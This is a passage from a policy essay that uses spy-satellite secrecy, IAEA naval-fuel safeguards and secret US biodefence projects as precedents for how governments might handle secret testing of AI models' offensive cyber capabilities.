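The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris five days later. Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower would promise only that the flights had ended, and the conference collapsed. Khrushchev also withdrew Eisenhower's invitation to visit the Soviet Union and threatened the countries that had lent their airfields. Norway, where Powers was supposed to land, protested to Washington. The conference might have failed anyway, because the two sides were far apart on Berlin. But Eisenhower later told a journalist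 that he had not realised how much damage the lie would do.

Khrushchev's two-day wait worked only because the Americans used it to commit themselves to a false story. If they had declined to comment, he would still have had a spy plane and a pilot to display, but he could not have shown that the American government had lied. Khrushchev had suggested in public that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight, which left both men a way to hold the conference. By then, however, silence would have looked like an admission, and the president would have seemed not to control his own spies.

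The comparison has limits, because the flight itself broke international law. Much of the anger was about the intrusion, and the Soviet Union would have been angry however the United States described the flight. Satellites broke no agreed rule, so the government could say less about them and still defend them if challenged.

After the U-2 shootdown, the United States became more secretive about its satellites. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, both Eisenhower and Kennedy had the shootdown in mind. Officials feared that if they acknowledged what the satellites could do, Soviet leaders would go beyond protests and start interfering with them. The Air Force had earlier talked quite openly about Samos, another spy satellite it was developing, but in 1962 the Pentagon dropped the Discoverer name and stopped disclosing the purpose of military launches.

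American silence about the satellites let the Soviet government ignore them. If the United States had boasted about them, Khrushchev would have had to respond in public or look weak. Silence also let American officials avoid telling another lie, which mattered because they might one day have to explain the programme to Congress. But it kept useful information from American citizens. Politicians had argued for years about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence, helped by Corona's photographs, had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, but voters could not see the evidence.

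An agency that tests AI models could face the U-2 problem if someone asked whether it had ever passed test results to people who plan attacks. Refusing to comment would irritate the developers, but a false denial would reassure them only until a former employee or a leaked file exposed it.

### How "peaceful" came to include spying

In June 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations committee on outer space to declare that spying from satellites was incompatible with mankind's aims in space. Under such a declaration, whether a satellite counted as peaceful would have depended on its purpose, and the American spy satellites would not have counted.

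The United States answered that December through Senator Albert Gore, a delegate to the General Assembly. He said that space should be used only for peaceful purposes, "that is, non-aggressive and beneficial". He added that no workable line divided military from non-military uses, noting that the astronauts of both countries were members of their armed forces. A navigation satellite can guide a warship as well as a merchant ship. Gore thought activities should be judged by whether they were consistent with the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force against other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

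This argument was convenient for a government with cameras in orbit, though that does not make it wrong. By then the Soviet Union had cameras there too, having put its first spy satellite into orbit in April 1962 under the scientific-sounding name Kosmos 4. It dropped its demand for a ban on spying from space in 1963, and in December the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for space that contained no such ban. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders changed their minds because a ban would now have covered their own satellites, although they also wanted an agreement.

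The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is mostly built on those principles. Article IV contains its military limits, which are much stricter for the Moon than for orbit:

| | In orbit around the earth | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Other weapons | Not mentioned | Testing banned |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not mentioned | Banned |
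| Military personnel | Not mentioned | Allowed for research and other peaceful purposes |
| "Exclusively for peaceful purposes" | Does not apply | Applies |

A spy satellite in orbit breaks none of these rules. The treaty's preamble recognises mankind's common interest in using outer space for peaceful purposes, but a preamble does not normally create obligations. Reading "peaceful" as only "non-aggressive" is harder to defend on the Moon, because aggression is illegal everywhere and the phrase would then add very little. The bans beside it also suggest that the negotiators meant something closer to "non-military". They seem to have accepted this stricter meaning for the Moon, where no government had plans it was unwilling to give up, and to have left the word out of the rule for orbit because two governments had such plans there.

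In 1972 the same two governments went further in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" or deliberately hide things from them. Everyone involved understood the phrase to mean chiefly satellites, but the agreements did not define it, so each country gained legal protection for its spy satellites without having to admit that it had any. Ten years earlier, the Soviet Union had been trying to outlaw spying from space.

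### The admissions

President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He wanted the Senate to approve another arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and he would have found it hard to argue that the United States could detect cheating without mentioning how. By then the satellites were barely a secret. Lyndon Johnson had told an audience in Nashville in 1967 that photography from space had shown how many missiles the enemy had, and that the United States had been building things it did not need. Newspapers printed his remarks, although he had asked not to be quoted.

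The government took much longer to admit the rest. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs the satellites, dates from 1961, but its existence was officially secret until September 1992. In February 1995 Vice President Al Gore, the senator's son, announced the release of about 800,000 Corona images taken between 1960 and 1972, according to *Corona Comes in From the Cold* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Carter's admission seems to have done no visible harm to the satellites, which suggests that officials could have made it earlier. An admission in 1962 would have been riskier, when the Soviet Union was still asking the United Nations to condemn the satellites.

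### Japan's stricter rule

Japan took the word "peaceful" more literally. In May 1969 the lower house of its parliament resolved that the country would develop and use space only for peaceful purposes, and the government interpreted "peaceful" as non-military, so Japan's armed forces could not have their own satellites, even for defence.

The rule began to weaken in the 1980s, when the navy wanted to use an American communications satellite. In 1985 the government decided that the armed forces could use satellites of a kind already in general use. This was sensible for telephone calls, since any shipping company could buy the same service. But the exception could grow without a new decision, because private companies kept making more powerful satellites.

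On 31 August 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, which had depended largely on the United States for pictures and warnings. That December the Japanese cabinet decided to build its own "information-gathering satellites". It placed them under its own office instead of the defence agency, and gave them disaster relief as a second purpose. Commercial companies were about to sell similarly sharp pictures, which helped the government argue that the 1985 exception applied. Japan launched the first two satellites in March 2003. The satellites did help with disasters, but few people doubted that North Korea was the main reason for building them.

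In May 2008, Parliament voted publicly to replace its own strict reading of peaceful use with the looser one. The Basic Space Law requires Japan's work in space to follow the pacifism of its constitution but also allows it to serve national security. A critic could fairly say that the vote came ten years late, since the government had already decided on satellites that the 1969 resolution was meant to exclude. Still, the strict reading had restrained the government for almost thirty years and made it defend each exception publicly, which the United States, with its looser reading, seldom had to do.

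### Observing and attacking

A defender of secret AI tests might cite the satellites as a precedent, since other states came to tolerate them. A hacking test on a closed network intrudes on foreign countries even less than a satellite does.

American planners used Corona's photographs to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but destroying those targets still required a bomber or a missile. By contrast, an AI model that finds a flaw in a foreign power station's software may also write the program that exploits it, so the test can produce most of what an attacker needs.

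The United States and the Soviet Union also had a reason to accept each other's spy satellites. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed Americans that they had overestimated the Soviet missile force, and from 1972 each side could use satellites to check that the other was keeping to arms control treaties. NSA tests of an American model don't tell the United States whether China is keeping a promise, or tell China anything about the United States. The American and Chinese governments might accept each other's testing of domestic models, but neither has the same reason to welcome it.

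A government cannot hide a satellite completely. In 1966 a teacher and his pupils at a school in Kettering, England, worked out from the orbits of Soviet satellites that the Soviet Union had a new launch site. Outsiders could count the spy satellites and often guess their purpose, even while the American and Soviet governments said nothing. An AI test run on a server inside a secure building produces nothing that outsiders can track.

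Using a test result to read a foreign ministry's mail most closely resembles flying the U-2, which took much the same kind of photographs as Corona but had to enter Soviet airspace to do so. An agency that breaks into a ministry's server likewise enters another state's property, even if it only looks. The legal arguments that protected the satellites depended on their staying in a place that no country owned.

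## Military nuclear work under peaceful-use safeguards

Inspectors have to enter a nuclear plant to measure its uranium, because outsiders cannot track it. In most countries they do this under rules meant to keep nuclear energy peaceful. The same rules let a government withdraw some of its uranium from inspection for secret military work, provided that it does not make a bomb.

### The nuclear bargain

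In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for farming, medicine and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, both promoting nuclear energy and checking on its use. Peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the making of material for weapons, according to the agency's inspection rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). A power reactor produces plutonium as well as electricity, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb.

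The IAEA's founders interpreted "peaceful" strictly, telling the agency to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not further any military purpose. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was narrower. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices", and agreed to let the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Military uses that do not involve an explosion remained lawful, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) explains. Because such uses, chiefly submarine reactors, are not peaceful activities, the duty to accept inspection does not cover them.

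The five states that kept their weapons accepted much less inspection. Britain and the United States have "voluntary offer" agreements with the agency, under which they report any nuclear material they send to states without weapons, according to the IAEA (2023). They can withhold anything from inspectors on national security grounds, and their weapons programmes are entirely secret. In return, the five states promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many other states think they have not kept that promise. Brazil (2026) told the treaty's review conference in May that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons make little sense unless the states that already have them disarm.

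### Accounting for the material

States without nuclear weapons sign a standard agreement, whose template the IAEA issued in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Inspections under it are meant to detect in good time whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. They divide a plant into areas, and for each area and period they calculate

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

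where *B* is the amount of material at the beginning, *R* the amount received or produced, *S* the amount shipped out or otherwise removed, and *E* the amount they measure at the end. *M* is the "material unaccounted for".

A plant that starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 80 kg and ships 90 kg should have 290 kg left. If inspectors measure 289 kg, the difference, *M*, is 1 kg, which may be only measurement error and residue in the pipes. If they measure 281 kg, *M* is 9 kg and needs an explanation. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (Rauf, 2026) gives 8 kg of separated plutonium or 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium as the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb.

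INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, covers diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore do not have to prove what missing plutonium was for, and a state cannot escape suspicion by keeping its purpose secret.

The agreement also protects secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must keep that information confidential. If a state regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, the inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. A government could let allies read the questions from an AI test on the same terms.

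### Paragraph 14

When a committee of the IAEA's board drafted the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, some countries, including Italy, wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 sets out how a state may remove nuclear material from inspection for this purpose.

Suppose a country wants to put 200 kg of enriched uranium into a submarine. It must tell the agency and make clear that this use does not conflict with any promise to keep the uranium in peaceful use. Such a promise is quite likely if the uranium came from abroad, because the supplier may have sold it on that condition. The country must also make clear that it will not use the uranium in a bomb while inspections are suspended.

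The country and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", how long the suspension will last or what circumstances will end it. During the suspension, the country keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its uninspected material, and of any exports of it. Inspections resume as soon as the uranium goes back into a peaceful activity.

The agency must agree promptly. Its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency therefore cannot refuse because it disapproves of submarines, or insist on learning how the reactor works.

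This procedure establishes how much uranium is no longer under inspection. If the 200 kg is weapon-grade, it is enough for eight bombs by the agency's own figure, and every other government can plan accordingly. The procedure does not establish that the uranium is in the submarine, and the return of the fuel would not necessarily settle the matter. If 130 kg comes back after 30 years, the submarine's reactor may have consumed all of the missing 70 kg, or it may have consumed 45 kg while the state took 25 kg for a bomb. To find out, an inspector would need to know how heavily the reactor had been used, or to analyse the used fuel. Navies guard such information because it reveals what their submarines can do. The bomb could also be almost 30 years old by then, too late for the inspection to count as timely detection.

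Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole and fears that several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium will end up outside the inspection system. "Loophole" is slightly unfair, since the drafters included the paragraph on purpose. But they wrote it for a situation that had not yet arisen, and they left the hard problem of how to check on fuel at sea to the first country to use the paragraph.

### The talks with Australia, Brazil and South Korea

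No country has yet concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* of November 2026. Three countries are now negotiating. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the plan two years later.

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapon-grade uranium, about 93% to 97% enriched | Low-enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium, up to 20% |
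| Source | Sealed reactors from the United States or Britain | Brazil's own programme | Made in South Korea from imported uranium; supplier not settled |
| Legal basis | Article 14 of its safeguards agreement | Article 13 of an agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate | Article 14 of its safeguards agreement |
| First formal step | Told the agency of its plan in September 2021 | Told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted an arrangement | Asked to begin talks in September 2026 |
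| Late 2026 | Still negotiating | Still negotiating | Held its first technical consultation on 8 October; talks continue through 2027 |

The risks differ between the programmes. Australia's uranium would be ready for use in a bomb, but it will arrive inside a welded reactor that never needs refuelling. Anyone who wanted the uranium would have to cut the submarine open, which a navy would find hard to explain. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Rauf asks whether it could reverse that promise. It could, but it would then have to build the plants to do so. Brazil's fuel would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but Brazil already has enrichment technology.

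The Australian submarines are part of AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In June 2026, Australia told the IAEA's Board of Governors, on behalf of all three, that talks were continuing on how to define the area for which inspectors will keep accounts and how to treat the new sites (Australian Permanent Mission, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). Inspectors already visit relevant places and take environmental samples. The three governments promise that the agency will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared plants or hidden any nuclear activity, which is much more than paragraph 14 requires. Rauf complains that after four years there is little sign that the Board, or probably even the agency's staff, knows the technical details.

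Under the AUKUS agreement on naval propulsion, Britain and the United States may transfer nuclear material to Australia only once Australia has an Article 14 arrangement, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. This lets the suppliers keep their leverage until the terms are agreed. An AI company could similarly refuse to hand over a reduced-safeguard model until the government had agreed in writing how it may use the model.

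Brazil sent the IAEA its first proposal for safeguards procedures in May 2022 (Brazil 2022), and its diplomats reported in May 2026 that senior inspectors had visited the relevant sites. They said the procedures would let the IAEA confirm that Brazil had not diverted material while protecting "sensitive technological and operational information". Rauf has heard that these talks have made more progress than Australia's, but other states still lack clear information about either country's talks.

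China has objected to AUKUS since the beginning. In November 2023, its ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, called the pact a typical double standard, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай насърчава задълбочени дискусии между членовете на МААЕ*. The charge has some basis, because the United States has tried for decades to keep other countries from getting weapon-grade uranium and now plans to give an ally a good deal of it. On 18 November 2026, Li extended the complaint to South Korea, arguing that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. The US State Department replied that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

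The AUKUS partners had given a longer answer in September, in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They argued that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines, that every state may negotiate with the agency in confidence, and that China was interfering for political reasons. They also promised that the finished arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action".

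The partners are probably right on the law, since paragraph 14 mentions only the state and the agency. China also has its own reasons to object, because its navy would face these submarines. Nobody inspects the fuel in China's own submarines. But the first arrangement that Australia or Brazil agrees will set a precedent for everybody else, as InDepthNews points out, and other states will see it only when it is finished. The phrase "appropriate action" leaves open whether the Board could reject the arrangement or only take note of it. Military secrecy does not fully explain why the drafts are confidential, because the agency's agreement under paragraph 14 must not involve classified knowledge. The negotiators could publish the proposed rules on reporting and timing now and withhold any technical details that a navy has volunteered.

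### India's peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India heavy water to run it. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar assurance about the heavy water. Neither supplier insisted on inspections. The reactor started up in 1960, and Indian scientists later extracted plutonium from its used fuel.

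On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing that plutonium under the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise. By then, American engineers had spent years planning to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, and the Soviet Union was using them in its oil and gas fields. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but it bans states without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever they call it. India had refused to join the treaty, so only its promises to Canada and the United States applied, and those depended on how "peaceful" was interpreted.

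Both suppliers warned India before its 1974 nuclear test. The United States said in 1970 that it would consider such an explosion a breach of the heavy water contract. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi that a test would force his government to reconsider its nuclear cooperation. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. Canada therefore knew three years before the test that India did not accept its reading, but the reactor was already running and India already had the plutonium. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, admitted, "The Pokhran test was a bomb."

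Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and suppliers tightened their rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons "for peaceful purposes" unless inspections covered the nuclear material involved (quoted in NPT Review Conference, 2000). In September 1974 a committee of exporters published a list of the equipment that would trigger this condition. Another group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting the next year. Its 1978 guidelines required buyers to promise formally not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device. From 1992 the group also expected buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, including what they had made themselves. It exempted India from that condition in 2008, at the urging of the United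 States.

The exporters had replaced a promise about purpose with one about a particular object. A promise to use AI test results only for "defensive" purposes could be evaded in the same way. Since 2018, the Pentagon's policy of "defending forward" has allowed Cyber Command to enter foreign networks to stop attacks at their source. An officer could use a flaw found in a safety test to break into a foreign server and sincerely call the operation defensive. A developer would do better to ask for a promise that nobody will use the results to enter a network without its owner's consent.

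### A published finding and a secret method

In 1947 Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting atomic explosions abroad. The air force built a secret network that relied mainly on aircraft carrying filter papers to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949 one of its planes, flying from Japan to Alaska, picked up more radioactivity than normal. Other aircraft followed the cloud across the Pacific and North America, and chemists worked out from the mixture of elements on the filters that an atomic explosion had occurred in late August. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August, without announcing it.

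The news surprised Washington, where the CIA was still reporting on 20 September that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953. A panel of scientists including Robert Oppenheimer confirmed the finding, and on 23 September President Truman announced that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He did not mention the planes or the filters. The Soviet news agency replied that the country was doing a lot of blasting for canals and power stations, and that it had known the secret of the bomb since 1947.

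Truman's announcement revealed to the Soviet government that the Americans could detect its tests. A competent Soviet physicist could probably have guessed how, but the guess would have been of limited use, because a country that tests in the open air can't stop the dust from drifting abroad. The greater harm was to credibility, since the public saw none of the evidence. Even Truman seems to have had doubts. A few days after leaving office in January 1953, he told a reporter that he was not convinced the Soviets had a bomb.

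An agency that tests AI models could announce that a model had passed a dangerous threshold and keep the test questions secret. If the model were on sale, outsiders could check the claim by testing it themselves, much as British scientists did their own analysis of debris that British aircraft had collected from the Soviet nuclear explosion. They could not do this if the claim concerned an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, because they would have no access to it.

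### Counting uranium and counting models

Much of paragraph 14 would work for AI. An agency that had received a reduced-safeguard model for protective testing and wanted to use it for something else could notify an overseer, declare that the new use breaks no promise to the developer, and agree on an end date. The overseer would not need to know what the operation was. The duty to account for quantities would be harder to apply.

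Nuclear bookkeeping works because a kilogram of uranium cannot be in two places at once. If someone takes 9 kg from a plant, the plant has 9 kg less, and the loss appears in *M*. Copying a model's weights to another network leaves the original in place, so an inspector finds nothing missing. One copy can also serve many users at once, so no amount of a model corresponds to 25 kg of uranium. Test results are even harder to account for, because an analyst who has read about a software flaw cannot give back that knowledge when the agreed period ends.

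Governments can count some of the things AI depends on, especially chips, so proposals for an AI treaty often rely on counting them. An agency could also keep a test model on numbered machines and log every use. That log would resemble a nuclear plant's records, but nuclear inspectors can check the plant's records by measuring the uranium, and even a secret warhead contains material that an instrument can detect.

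A count remains useful even after inspections break down. Shorouk News reported in June 2026 that the IAEA had been unable to verify what happened to about 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium since the country's war with Israel and the United States in June 2025. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten bombs. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. The inspectors don't know where the uranium is, but they know roughly how much they are looking for, and the stock cannot have grown by itself. A count would help less if a government lost track of an AI model, because one missing copy could be copied a thousand times in an afternoon.

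## Secret biodefence research under the weapons bans

Bacteria, like AI models, can be multiplied quickly, so the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 could not rely on counting the way nuclear inspectors do. Its ban instead depends largely on purpose, and a state may keep deadly germs to protect people from them. This exception is the closest precedent for testing an AI model's ability to attack in order to defend against such attacks.

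### What article I forbids

In the first part of Article I, states promise never to make, acquire or keep germs or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount. In the second, they renounce "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a laboratory may keep germs depends on the purpose. It may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, as long as that work justifies both the type and the amount. The ban on weapons and delivery devices has no exception for protective purposes. The convention doesn't mention research or define defensive work, and it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

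American officials supplied the missing definition, though not consistently. When President Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, his government still allowed research into their "offensive aspects" where defence required it. In 1975 a White House memorandum listed the permitted activities in more detail. Tucker writes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the list included studies of vulnerability but not the creation of new germs or of ways to turn them into weapons. He thinks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies clearly went beyond this list in the late 1990s.

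### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The public learned of that work on 4 September 2001, when the *New York Times* published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), which described three secret projects.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997, after receiving reports that at least one country was trying to buy a Soviet "bomblet", a small bomb that releases germs as a mist. Its spies tried to find one and failed, so the agency built a copy, and the contractor Battelle tested how well it spread a harmless substitute for germs. The copy lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need. The CIA's lawyers argued that the convention allowed the project because its intent was defensive, and a review led by a White House lawyer agreed. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again about whether the project was allowed and could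 not agree. A State Department official held that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

Tucker reports that a number of legal scholars took the same view, reasoning that the drafters made the ban on devices unconditional so that no state could collect all the components of a germ weapon and call it defence. The government could reply that the CIA designed its copy for measurement, so it was not "designed" for hostile purposes. But Soviet engineers had designed the bomblet to spread disease in war, and the CIA copied it for that reason. If only the builder's intention counted, a state could build any germ bomb for study, and the second part of article I would add very little to the first. The critics have the stronger case, although it would be stronger still if the copy had had a fuse.

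For Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anybody could buy. It wanted to show how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. According to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, it apparently also wanted to find out whether such a small plant gives off signs that would help someone recognise it. The plant produced only harmless substitutes, and the Pentagon's legal defence was that it had made no biological agents there. This is a good defence, because article I bans germs and the means of delivering them, and a factory that has produced no germs is neither. Officials worried about how Bacchus looked beside the other two projects. Some told Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had worked on a bomb,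 a factory and a more potent germ at the same time.

The germ was part of Project Jefferson, a broad programme that the Defense Intelligence Agency had run since 1997. Late that year Russian scientists published a paper on an altered anthrax strain that overcame Russia's own vaccine, at least in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to give American soldiers a different anthrax vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the strain. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but didn't send it. In early 2001 the agency took over a plan to have Battelle reproduce the strain.

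On the afternoon of the newspaper report, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke told journalists that nobody had yet made the strain. In the transcript, International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), she argues that the convention lets a state keep small quantities of a known agent to study protection against it. The argument is persuasive here, since the surest way to find out whether a vaccine stops a strain is to test it against that strain. Even Tucker, who opposes most work of this kind, would allow tests against engineered germs that another country has already made, if the president approved each test after a review by several agencies.

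He worries more about what happens to the germ afterwards. A second laboratory would have the strain, and he thinks trusted insiders are more likely than burglars to steal such material. Within weeks of the report, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

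### What other states knew

Parties to the convention exchange yearly declarations about their biological work, but the United States had not declared any of the three projects. For years it had presented its declarations as a model for others. Tucker writes that the Bush administration seemed to excuse the omissions by implying that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. That might explain why Clear Vision, a CIA project, was missing, but Bacchus and Jefferson were Pentagon projects.

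Parts of the American government didn't know about this research either. The Pentagon never reported Bacchus to the White House, and nobody briefed President Clinton on the programmes, although he took a strong interest in germ weapons. These programmes were deep secrets by Pozen's measures. The CIA, however, maintained that it had told National Security Council staff and the relevant committees in Congress about its own work.

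When a journalist asked Clarke whether the report had threatened the United States, she said she did not think the details revealed had "done any harm to the program". If she was right, the government could have declared the projects in the same detail years earlier. But she was speaking only hours after publication and had good reason to sound calm.

A few weeks before the report appeared, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and inspections to the convention. It argued, in a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), that the protocol would not improve "our ability to verify BWC compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the secret projects were a significant reason for the rejection. Asked whether this was true, Clarke replied "Absolutely not", then objected,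 among other things, that inspections would reveal information about American biodefence. Battelle's laboratory would probably have been open to inspectors.

Foreign governments reacted quietly. One European official complained to Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, American allies said privately that they would have protested in public if not for the attacks of 11 September. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". He would have allowed some such experiments if scientists did them openly. He said that when a secret programme becomes public, other people ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and choose the harshest interpretation.

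### The Soviet institutes

The largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention looked like medical work from the outside. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the ban and was one of the three governments that held the official copies. In about 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian organisation making drugs and vaccines. There and in military laboratories, tens of thousands of people worked on turning anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. Some of Biopreparat's institutes did make medicines, so a visitor could have seen real civilian work and been reassured.

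In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and maintained this until the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had been responsible. American intelligence agencies had long suspected that the Soviets were making germ weapons, but they learned the extent of the programme only when senior scientists defected.

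The Soviet programme was much larger than the three American projects, and it produced weapons in quantity. But the Soviet government also insisted that its work was defensive, as Miller and colleagues note, and Iraq did the same in the 1980s. A foreign diplomat who read about Clear Vision in 2001 had already heard two governments give the same assurance falsely.

Secrecy also misled the Soviets about the United States. Many Biopreparat scientists believed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that the Americans were still making them. In December 1991 Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, toured American sites with a Soviet delegation. By his own account, the visit convinced him that the weapons programme had ended, but officials in Moscow wanted a report that it still existed. He moved to the United States the next year.

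### Threat characterisation after 2001

After the anthrax letters, US government spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Some of it paid for a new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick in Maryland, run by the Department of Homeland Security. One of the centre's tasks is "threat characterisation", which means using experiments and computer models to find out what a germ attack could do.

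In 2004 the centre's deputy director presented its planned work, which included modifying germs, packaging them and spreading them. Okutani (2007) reports in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* that officials at first meant to classify all of it. Leonard, who had found nothing illegal in the 2001 projects, co-wrote an article called "Biodefense crossing the line" with two other specialists. Colonel Gerald Parker, a Homeland Security official, responded to the general worry by promising that the centre would make germs more dangerous only when it had reliable information that somebody else might already have done so, and not merely to see what would happen.

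Parker's rule is sensible and would have permitted Jefferson, but outsiders could not tell whether the centre was following it, because the information that justified an experiment could itself be secret. Tucker describes the result as a security dilemma: other countries cannot judge American intentions, so they react to what the laboratories are able to do and start similar work themselves. Enemark concludes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the American projects made germ attacks more likely by weakening the norm against spreading disease deliberately. That fear is reasonable but very hard to test, since such attacks are rare and their perpetrators seldom explain themselves.

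The scientific case for the work goes back to 1942, when an American committee wrote that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense". Okutani's history gives it only mixed support. The committee assumed Germany was developing germ weapons, and the Allies built a large programme to match one that did not exist. The only successful new vaccine of the war, against a cattle disease called rinderpest, came from a project that began without studying rinderpest as a weapon. By 1969 the United States had an arsenal of germ weapons and had done hundreds of tests, but only two of its vaccines against such weapons counted as safe and effective. This record does not prove that studying attack is useless for defence, because in the 1950s the army chose to deter enemies by threatening to retaliate and so had less interest in vaccines.

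From 1969 until the 1990s the army's biodefence laboratory worked almost entirely in the open. Foreign scientists worked there, and the laboratory developed a vaccine against Argentine haemorrhagic fever with Argentine researchers. Okutani doubts that any government would let Americans test a drug on its citizens if the drug came from a classified programme. The laboratory kept its work unclassified even after the Sverdlovsk leak. It had much less money than the Soviet weapons scientists, and Okutani finds it unclear whether its treatments kept up with what those scientists were inventing.

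By 2007 the new centre was less secretive than its founders had planned, and most of its 35 to 50 projects a year were unclassified. Projects were classified if they drew on intelligence or exposed a serious weakness. The centre could still act on secret results. In one case, its researchers found a threat to the water supply that could be removed by changing certain standards, such as temperature settings, and the Department of Agriculture issued the new standard without explaining why. Officials could handle some flaws found by AI models in the same way, but software patches are harder to issue discreetly because attackers compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

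The Department of Homeland Security also set up a group to check that its projects complied with the weapons bans. Every project leader fills in a checklist of 22 questions, covering matters such as whether the project would make a germ more harmful and whether it involves equipment for spreading germs. Staff then sort the projects:

- If they see no concern, the group gets a summary of two or three paragraphs.
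- If other people might reasonably be suspicious, for example because the project produces data on a critical weakness, the group also gets a briefing.
- If the project involves an especially worrying kind of experiment, or amounts of a germ that could raise questions about its purpose, the members must sign for it.

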